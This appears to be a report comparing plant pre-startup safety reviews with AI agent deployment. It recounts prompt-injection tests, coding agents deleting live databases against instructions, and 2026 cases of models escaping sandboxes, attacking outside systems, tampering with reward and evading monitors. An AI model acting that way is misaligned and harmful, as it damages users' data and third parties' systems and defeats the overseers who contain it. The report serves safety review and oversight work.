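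The retesting needed depended on whether ENEOS Materials kept the old model or installed a new one. The column had changed in either case, so engineers needed to update the simulator and check the controller against the modified plant. If the model was new, they also needed to repeat the tests of the controller's own behaviour. Yokogawa had used information from the 35-day run to improve the model, so an improved version that took control in April could not have first gone through another six months with operators entering its settings. None of the companies' accounts describes the retest.

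Staff were later working on another version, which they hoped would hold the level within 2 percent of its target instead of 5. They said they could go straight back to the current model if the new one failed. Keeping the old model is sensible, but it offers protection only while it still suits the plant, so reviewers would have to check it as well as the model in use after each modification.

### What the December 2025 guidance asks for

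The Yokkaichi controller had been running for more than three years when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published voluntary advice on such systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) covers AI in operational technology, meaning computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment.

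It tells owners to consider first, as ENEOS Materials did, whether an established technology would do the job. They should then test the AI on dedicated test equipment, move to more realistic trials that include real control hardware, and connect it to the working plant only after it has performed well enough in those trials. The tests should cover delays and compatibility with existing equipment. Owners should also set thresholds at which the plant falls back to ordinary automation or manual control, and update their safety and emergency procedures to cover the AI's possible failures and how to bypass or replace it.

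CISA wants training to maintain operators' manual skills and teach them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate sensor. Nobody made that kind of check at Texas City. CISA also asks owners to log the AI's decisions under a separate identity, so that investigators can distinguish the AI's actions from an operator's.

The agencies are more cautious than ENEOS Materials about letting AI act alone. They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. At Yokkaichi, operators only monitor the controller in normal running. Its fixed limits and the interlocks reduce the danger, and four years of reported operation are evidence in its favour, but a plant following the guidance would still build in points at which a person must intervene. The agencies are stricter about large language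 models, the technology behind chatbots and many AI agents, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

The guidance covers most of what a PSSR would check, but spreads it over 25 pages of general advice. It does not require a named person to confirm, before the AI is connected, that the tests are complete and the operators are ready. An owner could follow much of it and still start up with a test unfinished, as Bayer did.

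## A language model given a browser and a terminal (ChatGPT agent, 2025)

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer of its own. The agent could act on most websites, run code and read its user's files, whereas the controller at Yokkaichi could move only two valves. One of the examples in OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) was a request to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients.

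Nobody can list every action a model might take on the web, so OpenAI had to test samples of the agent's behaviour and limit what its tools could access.

### What each tool added

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), a report on the product's tests and safeguards, describes an agent that combined two earlier products, deep research and Operator. Deep research searched the web over many steps and wrote reports. Operator used a remote browser by looking at the page, clicking and typing. The agent also had a terminal for running code, and connectors for accessing applications such as Google Drive.

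| Tool | Main hazard | Main limits at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Visual browser | Unwanted purchases, messages or changes to the user's accounts | Confirmation by the user, supervision on sensitive sites, blocked websites |
| Text browser | Hostile instructions on web pages | Training, automated monitors and filters |
| Terminal | Code that sends data out or fetches something harmful | Downloads of images and certain datasets only |
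| Connectors | Private data reaching the wrong person or site | Confirmation by the user, monitors |

The tools were riskier in combination because a connector could supply private data, a web page could supply a hostile instruction, and the browser could send the data out. OpenAI acknowledged that hostile instructions could do more harm than in earlier launches because the agent had more tools at the same time. Testing each tool alone would miss this risk, just as separate tests of a level gauge and its alarm can miss a mismatch in scale between them.

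The model was also new. It belonged to the same family as OpenAI's earlier o3 model but had extra training for this product. If the agent scored differently from an earlier product, the cause could be the model, the tools or both.

### Tests with planted instructions and harmful tasks

An attacker can hide text on a web page that directs a visiting agent to do something its user never asked for. Security researchers call this a prompt injection. OpenAI measured how often the model resisted, and compared it with two versions of Operator, one built on GPT-4o and one on o3:

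| Test | ChatGPT agent | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring planted instructions, text browser | 99.5% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Ignoring planted instructions, visual browser | 95% | 82% | 89% |
| Protecting data already in the conversation | 78% | 75% | 80% |
| Protecting data the agent would have to fetch | 67% | 58% | 75% |

The agent was better than the newer Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions but worse at protecting data. In the last test, a third of the attacks succeeded. The attacks were deliberately difficult, and OpenAI tested the model without its monitors, filters and other defences. OpenAI did not publish a figure with all the defences in place, so the results don't show how often attacks would succeed against the finished product.

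OpenAI also tested whether the agent refused harmful tasks set by its own user. It refused 98.5 percent of tasks that invaded someone's privacy and 97 percent of prohibited financial tasks such as gambling. It refused only 89 percent of high-stakes financial tasks such as account transfers, while the newer Operator refused 98 percent.

Some of the samples were very small. Staff gave the agent eight tasks in which it might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. At 95 percent confidence, that result is still consistent with a failure rate as high as 31 percent.

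### Confirmation, supervision and network limits

OpenAI trained the agent to ask the user before completing a purchase, sending an email or taking another step with outside consequences. In testing, it asked in 91 percent of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considered too low because of flaws in the test. Among the most serious steps, it asked before every financial transaction and permission change, and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages.

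This safeguard's weakness is that it relies on the model to identify which steps need confirmation. A planted instruction that makes a harmful step look routine could also prevent the confirmation request, so the safeguard is less independent than an interlock with its own sensor.

Watch Mode was meant to keep a person involved on sensitive sites, such as email or banking. It paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This check could confirm that the user was there, but not that they were paying attention or would recognise a mistake.

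The terminal could use the network only to download images, certain datasets and related information, whether or not anyone was watching. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory, so an attacker could not use the agent to extract what it had stored from earlier conversations.

OpenAI wrote that it might revisit Watch Mode, the terminal limits and the decision on memory. Relaxing any of them would be worth reviewing even if the model stayed the same, because the earlier tests and risk judgements relied on those protections.

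### Why OpenAI treated the agent as "High" in biology

Under OpenAI's internal framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. Its previous models were already close to the threshold, and the company reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model past it. A plant that assesses each modification separately can likewise miss their combined effect.

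The tools contributed to the improvement. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that required finding and analysing several sources, and about as well on other tasks. On ten questions that depended on searching the scientific literature, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. However, the sample was small, and SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, which favours almost any other model.

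OpenAI disclosed in the system card that the agent's behaviour apparently changed during other SecureBio tests. It began answering after a single short step instead of a long series of searches and calculations, and its scores fell below o3's. Reviewers in a PSSR should have such tests repeated, because the results may not describe the system that is about to start.

Treating the agent as High required additional safeguards. OpenAI trained the model to refuse help with biological weapons and to withhold detailed, practical instructions on research that could also be used for harm. A fast classifier searched all the agent's traffic for biological content, and a slower reasoning model checked whether that content was dangerous. Staff could ban users, and OpenAI offered selected researchers rewards for finding ways around the safeguards.

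In tests, the classifier caught 96 percent of biology-related content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in a difficult set. If both figures applied to the same content and the misses were independent, the two monitors together would catch:

0.96 × 0.838 = about 80 percent

The model itself responded safely to 87.9 percent of difficult prompts from expert testers. On the same assumptions, about 2.4 percent of those prompts would lead to a harmful answer reaching the user (0.121 × 0.196). The true share could be higher, because a prompt that gets past the model may also get past the monitor, much as one open login at Bayer could let someone bypass both interlocks.

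In outside testing, the UK AI Security Institute identified seven general attack methods that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven and planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested the system for 40 hours and found three partial weaknesses. It considered the agent more resistant than comparable models but warned that its reliance on monitoring could be a single point of failure.

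OpenAI also gave people without biology training two quizzes about dangerous biological agents. On one, the average score was 50.5 percent with ChatGPT agent and 44.7 percent without it. On the other, it was 36.9 percent with ChatGPT agent and 37.8 percent without it. The study was only large enough to detect a big effect, so it does not rule out a smaller benefit to a malicious novice.

### Which checks later products kept

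OpenAI kept the user controls in its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. According to OpenAI, the agent still asks before sensitive steps and pauses when the user leaves a sensitive page. Users can also run the agent while logged out of all sites, which prevents it from acting on their accounts. In February 2026, OpenAI added "Elevated Risk" warnings and a more restrictive Lockdown Mode, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces New Safeguards in ChatGPT to Prevent AI Prompt Injection* (2026).

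OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the company reran the image tests it had introduced with ChatGPT agent. It also tested whether the model's actions, as well as its final answer, were safe. In automated tests, resistance to planted instructions rose from 96.23 to 99.79 percent. The attacks differed from those used in 2025, so comparing these results with ChatGPT agent's 67 percent doesn't measure progress.

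OpenAI dropped two older sets of planted-instruction tests, one for connectors and one for search and function calling (the way a model operates a tool). It said recent models had saturated them, scoring too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between models. Yet NeuralTrust, an AI security vendor, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, had scored 1.000 on connectors but only 0.910 on function calling in June. A saturated test can still catch an old fault that returns in a new version, which is why plants retest alarms that have passed every year.

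Behaviour can also get worse between versions. According to NeuralTrust's reading of OpenAI's June system card, Sol took unauthorised actions, including deleting infrastructure, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that Astra is significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions. OpenAI also monitors all external use of tools by Astra, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the monitor can pause or stop an agent that makes destructive changes nobody requested.

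Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tests coding, computer use and browser use separately, as it did in its system card of June 2026. In July it reported that Claude Opus 5 was about as safe as its predecessor or safer across its agent tests.

Anthropic published test results for its browser extension with safeguards on and off, a comparison missing from OpenAI's 2025 card. An automated attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment. Its attacks succeeded 8.0 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 7.6 percent with the original safeguards and 1.4 percent with improved ones. The original safeguards therefore added almost no protection for this model, which would have been hard to tell from a list of the safeguards in place.

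### Do safety tests in conversation carry over to tools?

ChatGPT agent did better than o3 in all eleven categories of OpenAI's harder conversation tests, but worse than the o3 version of Operator at refusing account transfers and protecting data. The models and tests differed, so this comparison can't show what effect the tools had. Chiang, Lee and colleagues had already concluded in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?* (2025) that several differences between web agents and plain models helped make the agents more vulnerable.

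*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separated some of these differences by giving eight open models the same harmful requests under four conditions. The models first answered in ordinary conversation. The researchers then added general encouragement to use tools, without supplying any. Next they made tools visible but told the models to reply in words, and finally they told the models to carry out the request.

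Encouragement alone had little effect. Once tools were visible, refusals fell in all eight models, by 6 to 55 percentage points depending on the model and the wording. By the final step, the total drop was 15.5 to 84.4 points. Llama-3.1-8B refused 94 percent of requests in conversation but fewer than 10 percent when instructed to act. Gemma-4-12B's refusal rate fell only from 93.5 to 78 percent. Part of the drop may come from a change in scoring, because another model judged the conversational replies, but software checked for relevant function calls once tools were available.

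The differences were smaller when the tools could only examine images. Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested 11 models, including commercial ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on three sets of harmful requests that combined text and pictures. The tools let the models zoom in, label objects, read text and run code on the image. Every model failed to refuse more often with tools, by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points. GPT-5.4 had the smallest increase, from 14.6 to 16.8 percent, and on one of the three sets its rate rose by less than a point.

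Takehi and colleagues also gave models a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture. The failure rates were almost the same as with a real zoom, at 34.2 and 34.0 percent, so using a tool may matter more than what the tool returns. Repeating the original request just before the model answered reduced failures. But these models were answering questions about pictures, so the study is weak evidence of how often a model would misuse a bank account or a database.

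A different problem is whether a refusal in conversation predicts what the model will do with the same request when it has tools. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote 2,304 prompts for simulated finance, healthcare, education and legal systems. They calculated the following for five open models:

unsafe tool calls on requests refused in conversation ÷ all requests refused in conversation

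Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in conversation, but about 150 of those (52 percent) led to an unsafe call when tools were available. The lowest figure was 10 percent, for Command R 7B, but that model seldom used tools, and every call it made on a harmful request under normal prompting was unsafe.

This measure counts requests that went from safe to unsafe but not those that went from unsafe to safe. In three of the five models, the overall rate of unsafe calls was lower than the rate at which the model failed to refuse in conversation. The two rates measure different things, but the comparison is a reason not to treat the study as proof that tools always make a model more dangerous. The study is better evidence that a refusal in conversation does not reliably predict what the model will do. The prompts also differed between settings, because those used with tools named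 specific tools.

Agents can also break rules when handling ordinary requests. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) reports 1,500 trials in which two open models handled money transfers with a limit of $1,000 each. Llama 3.1 never broke the rules in conversation, but with a transfer tool it attempted or completed prohibited transfers in 12 to 85 percent of trials, depending on how the request was worded. On emergency requests, Mistral 7B gave rule-breaking advice in 18 percent of trials without tools and broke the rules in the same share with them. Mistral's results contradict the abstract's claim that both models complied perfectly in conversation. The study also tested only one task and two older models.

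Even a refusal given while tools are available can be misleading. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six commercial and open models in 17,420 runs and scored both the text and the tool calls from each run. In 219 cases, a model attempted a forbidden call despite explicit safety instructions, then refused in its final text. Testers therefore have to read the log of actions as well as the answer. The models had tools in every run, so the study can't show what adding tools changed, although Gupta and colleagues describe it as comparing plain conversation with tool use.

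Together, the studies give strong reason to retest a model when it gets tools, but they don't provide a single correction that a developer could apply to its conversation scores. The drop in refusals ranged from almost none to most of them, and the largest drops came from open models that are smaller and older than the best commercial systems of 2026. Instructions also affected the results. Gupta and colleagues found that safety reminders cut Gemma 3 27B's rate from 25 to 3 percent, but Qwen3-14B's only from 63 to 39 percent. A review therefore needs to use the instructions and tools that the finished product will have.

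### Coding agents with access to live systems

A coding agent made by Replit deleted data from a live database in July 2025, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was using Replit's agent during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to make changes. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told him that restoring the data would not work, but Lemkin recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, then announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent could only plan. If the databases had been separate from the start, an agent working on the development version could not have reached the live data.

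Nine months later, PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, lost its live database and its backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* gives the date as April 24, 2026. The company's coding agent, Cursor running on Claude Opus 4.6, deleted both in nine seconds with one command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. ChatAI's *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that Railway's chief executive later helped restore data. That source is weaker and gets the date wrong, so it is unclear how much data was permanently lost.

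*AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that PocketOS's agent had written instructions not to run destructive or irreversible commands unless someone explicitly requested them. But the agent had access to the live system and wasn't confined to a test environment, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*. The instructions did not remove the agent's ability to delete the database, and Railway's system let the same command delete the backups.

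Most of this account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, who blamed the wider industry for connecting agents to live systems too quickly. His own company had also accepted the risk by giving the agent that access. A reviewer could have found the danger without predicting the agent's behaviour, by using the agent's login to delete a dummy database. The test would have shown that nothing blocked the command and that the backups disappeared too. Technicians test an interlock the same way, by trying the action it is supposed to prevent.

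TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommended that software check every tool call against the user's permissions and that a person approve destructive operations. Before connecting an agent, a company can test both controls and practise restoring its data from a backup that the agent can't reach.

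## Restarts at OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of 2026

PocketOS gave its coding agent access to the live database. In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside systems from test and training environments that the companies believed were closed. OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work, changed their safeguards and decided for themselves when to restart. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also lists Google among the companies with reports of AI misbehaviour.

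| Work that stopped | When it stopped | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff use of OpenAI's long-horizon model | Before July | Limited access, several weeks before July 20 |
| OpenAI's training of its latest models for release | After the July attack on Hugging Face | Smaller runs after two weeks, the largest on August 28 |
| Anthropic's external cybersecurity evaluations | After the incidents it disclosed on July 30 | By August 31 |
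| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | The same period, for several weeks | Most by August 31 |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of its most advanced models | September 20 | October 1 |

### The long-horizon model

OpenAI built an internal model to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a geometry conjecture, and OpenAI let some staff use it under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it.

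In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the public benchmark it was working on asked entrants to post on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instruction instead, spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment, so that it could post there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method and used it in their own work.

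OpenAI paused internal use, wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and gave users a clearer view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something nobody would approve. For example, an agent might open a private file, summarise it and put the summary on a shared page. A filter that checks each step separately could allow all three, even though together they publish private information.

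When this monitor finds signs that the model is bypassing a limit, it can pause the session and ask the user to review it and decide whether to continue. Users know the task best, but they also want it finished, so if the alert concerns a security limit, a second person ought to decide.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards switched on. This is a form of calibration, because staff already knew which actions the monitor should flag. OpenAI reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that the ones they missed were all low-severity. It gives no counts, so outsiders can't work out how often the monitor misses unwanted actions. The model also did not always repeat its old behaviour, so a replay without trouble might be weak evidence that the safeguards work.

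At least one of the misses looks worse than "low-severity". The model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a machine, and only a timeout prevented damage. A chemical plant would normally rate a near miss like this by the damage it could have caused.

OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It has since tuned the monitor to interrupt people less. Each adjustment can change what the monitor catches, so the replay is worth repeating every time, just as technicians retest an alarm after changing its set point.

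### The pause after the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that account on July 20. The next day, it disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had intended them to stay in a sandbox, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains.

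OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored more limited code execution, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one to decide which could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that trained the controller at Yokkaichi, on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that this pause had lasted two weeks and that the largest planned run was still on hold.

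The attack was only one reason for the slowdown. On August 7, OpenAI had said that its unreleased Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for such a model during development, even if the company does not plan to release it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until those safeguards were in place and that it had voluntarily told the White House.

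During the pause, engineers more strictly isolated all workloads that run code written by a model. They added network barriers meant to keep a single failure from opening a path to the internet, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access. OpenAI said the work came at "great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

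OpenAI said on August 18 that it would use smaller training runs to study the models' behaviour and test the safeguards before starting the largest run. It started that run ten days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the new safety and security requirements were in place by then, but does not give the results of the smaller runs. Some small experimental runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI did publish tests of Astra. In one experiment, researchers gave models very hard tasks in a simulated environment and placed tempting targets around it to see whether the models would attack those instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went after the targets in 56 percent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI did not say how many tests it ran.

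However, the run that restarted on August 28 was training a future version of Astra, and a model's behaviour can change during training, so good results for one version may not hold for the next, as OpenAI soon found. On September 28, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still named it as a model the company had held back.

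OpenAI also wrote that its production safeguards at the time would probably have prevented the July attack. Even if true, this is weak support for restarting research, because researchers deliberately switch off some of those safeguards to measure what a model can do.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, independently investigated the July attack, and OpenAI had published its review by the end of August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents could therefore reach one another as well as the internet, but OpenAI had not mentioned the contact between agents in its August 18 announcement. The largest run restarted two days after METR's review appeared, and in the autumn OpenAI's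 testers still found ways for agents to communicate between tasks that should have been separate.

### Verifying that a test environment is closed

Anthropic found its incidents by searching old records after OpenAI's disclosure. On July 30 it reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. An outside partner had built the evaluation environments, and a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access.

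Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It halted external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones too.

Plant operators face a similar problem with valves. At Bayer, checking the steam valve itself would have shown that the reading on the screen was false. The nearest equivalent for a test environment is to try to connect to the outside from within the sandbox and confirm that the attempt fails. A configuration file or a sentence in the prompt shows only what an engineer intended.

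The timing of the check also matters. Operators check valves shortly before a startup because somebody may have moved them since the last one. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation. Evaluators may run the same test thousands of times, so software will have to make most of these checks.

Closing the main connection may not be enough if smaller ones stay open. At Bayer, unwanted solvent got in through a small instrument line. After July, OpenAI cut most of its research models' internet connections but kept a few services for logging, measurement and authentication. OpenAI's testers later found weaknesses in almost all of these services, Business Standard reports.

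A closed valve holds back the same liquid in the same way each time, but an agent can try many routes out of a sandbox, including some that the engineers never considered. One failed connection attempt therefore doesn't prove that the sandbox will hold. Anthropic asks partners to have the model under test search the sandbox for weaknesses and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People must supervise the test closely, and the sandbox must have no internet access and should ideally sit inside a second one. The result applies only to that model, so a more capable model needs a new test.

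Partners must also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for a solution elsewhere. Prompts must state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network, whereas a statement that there is no internet becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as part of the simulation.

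Anthropic resumed its external evaluations with these rules in place. It had also paused, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the tasks and simulated settings in which models train. By August 31 most of this training was running again. Some environments still needed human review, and others needed a new version of the monitor.

The company had carried out a more thorough restart in the spring, before any of the incidents came to light. Its staff had been making training environments faster than they could check them, so in April it froze all changes to the environments in use for about a month. Reviewers flagged more than 10 percent of these environments for problems such as broken tasks or ways to cheat. Each flagged environment had to be fixed and certified again before it could return to training. This was close to a PSSR, but it covered training and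 not the evaluations, during which the models got out.

An experiment supports the decision to check the training tasks as well as their containment. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models could cheat. In later simulations, the model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. Another AI model simulated the results of every action, so the experiment can't show how often such behaviour would occur on real systems.

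### Restarting before the investigation is finished

Anthropic resumed its evaluations while it was still studying why the models had acted as they did. It later changed its account in two ways.

The first change was that the number of known incidents rose from three to four. For its July report, Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a fourth incident, from January, in a set that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as serious. Finding the known cases is a useful check on the method, but it can't rule out a kind of incident that both scans would miss.

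Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July, it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence with bias and pursued their task recklessly. When researchers edited the Claude Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

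Whether the August restart was premature depends heavily on the fix to the environments' isolation. Anthropic says that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been closed as intended, and a fix to the isolation works whatever the model's reasons were. But Anthropic could not yet count on the models to behave well if the isolation failed again. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 engaged in the behaviours under test about 30 percent of the time.

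Congressional criticism has focused on detection. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest incident then known had gone unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Casar's office saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The January case went unnoticed for more than twice as long, which strengthens this criticism.

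### OpenAI's second pause, in September

After the summer, OpenAI trained its most advanced models in what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages with no live connection. On September 20, a model in training got out of it through a configuration error and reached an external chatbot. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most advanced models for 11 days.

During its 11-day pause in frontier model training, OpenAI tested its defences by having its strongest models search for ways out, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI made repairs, tightened network security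 and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before it resumed training on October 1.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's developers had corrected the code in February, before anyone knew that the error was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Companies that used the latest release were therefore still running the flawed code, just as a plant is still exposed to a hazard when a repair has been drawn up but not installed.

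OpenAI's main finding was that its agents had found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that are difficult to use, or easy ones that monitors would detect. The safety of the restart therefore depends on how good the monitors are and how quickly people respond to them.

The public learned about these tests on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems from earlier in the year. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they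 had not verified the fixes. Under OSHA's rule, employers also confirm their own repairs, but an inspector can check them.

OpenAI plans to keep training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that the company has not said what those safeguards would have to achieve. Setting that standard now would make it harder to lower later, when researchers want internet access again.

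### Monitoring as a condition of restart

Both companies made better monitoring a condition of restarting. Their earlier monitoring had covered the areas where staff expected trouble. Before July, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of its best models and its most important training runs, and had not monitored every run that used tools. Anthropic says its earlier security work had not covered evaluations, especially those run by partners.

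OpenAI's new system starts with fast detectors that inspect the model's internal activity for every piece of text it produces. They pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI reviewers. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added roughly 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

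To test the system, OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the July attack. In the replay, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Even if staff had used their full half hour, they would have had more than a day left before the break-in.

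The September incident was a harder test of the monitors because nobody had chosen it in advance. They flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to look at the alert three minutes later. That was a fast human response, but the model had already reached the internet. An alert after 15 minutes would also have come far too late to save PocketOS's database. Anthropic's new monitor for evaluations is more like an interlock than an alarm, because it blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and then alerts a person.

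False alarms are a problem for either design. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 10,000 runs involve a real breach. A monitor catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other 9,990:

9 ÷ (9 + 0.02 × 9,990) = about 4 percent

Only about one alert in 23 is real, so a reviewer who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right 96 percent of the time and would miss every breach. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false positives, and it is tightening its criteria for dismissing warnings. The reviewers are therefore worth testing along with the monitor before a restart, for instance by mixing a few known breaches in with the alerts.

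Monitors that rely on a model's written reasoning can also fail along with the model, like two interlocks that share a sensor. When Anthropic tested its new monitors on the old incidents, the ones that block actions live caught them reliably. The ones that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because they accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. A log of network connections would not have had this problem, since it doesn't depend on what the model wrote.

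### Safety cases for training runs

On September 28, during its second pause, OpenAI proposed a more formal check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that "structured safety documentation" should be required before any reinforcement learning run on the most advanced models continues. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

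*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already suggested that developers use safety cases to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. Feakins, Habli and Morgan stress in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and that each one applies to a given context. A case for training a model in a closed environment would therefore not cover the same model once employees use it with their own files.

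A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this model can't cause serious harm outside its training environment during this run". The developer divides it into smaller claims, for example that the network is closed, that a monitor would catch an escape, and that staff would respond in time. Each needs evidence, such as the results of an attack by test agents or a timed drill. The developer should also state what would disprove each claim. The escape of September 20 would have disproved the claim that the network was closed, and the run would have had to stop until someone had fixed the network and revised the safety case.

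*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the most detailed account of the rules. The safety case must cover how staff train the model to behave, how they contain it and how they monitor it. A different team member then writes a dissent report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk separately, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run.

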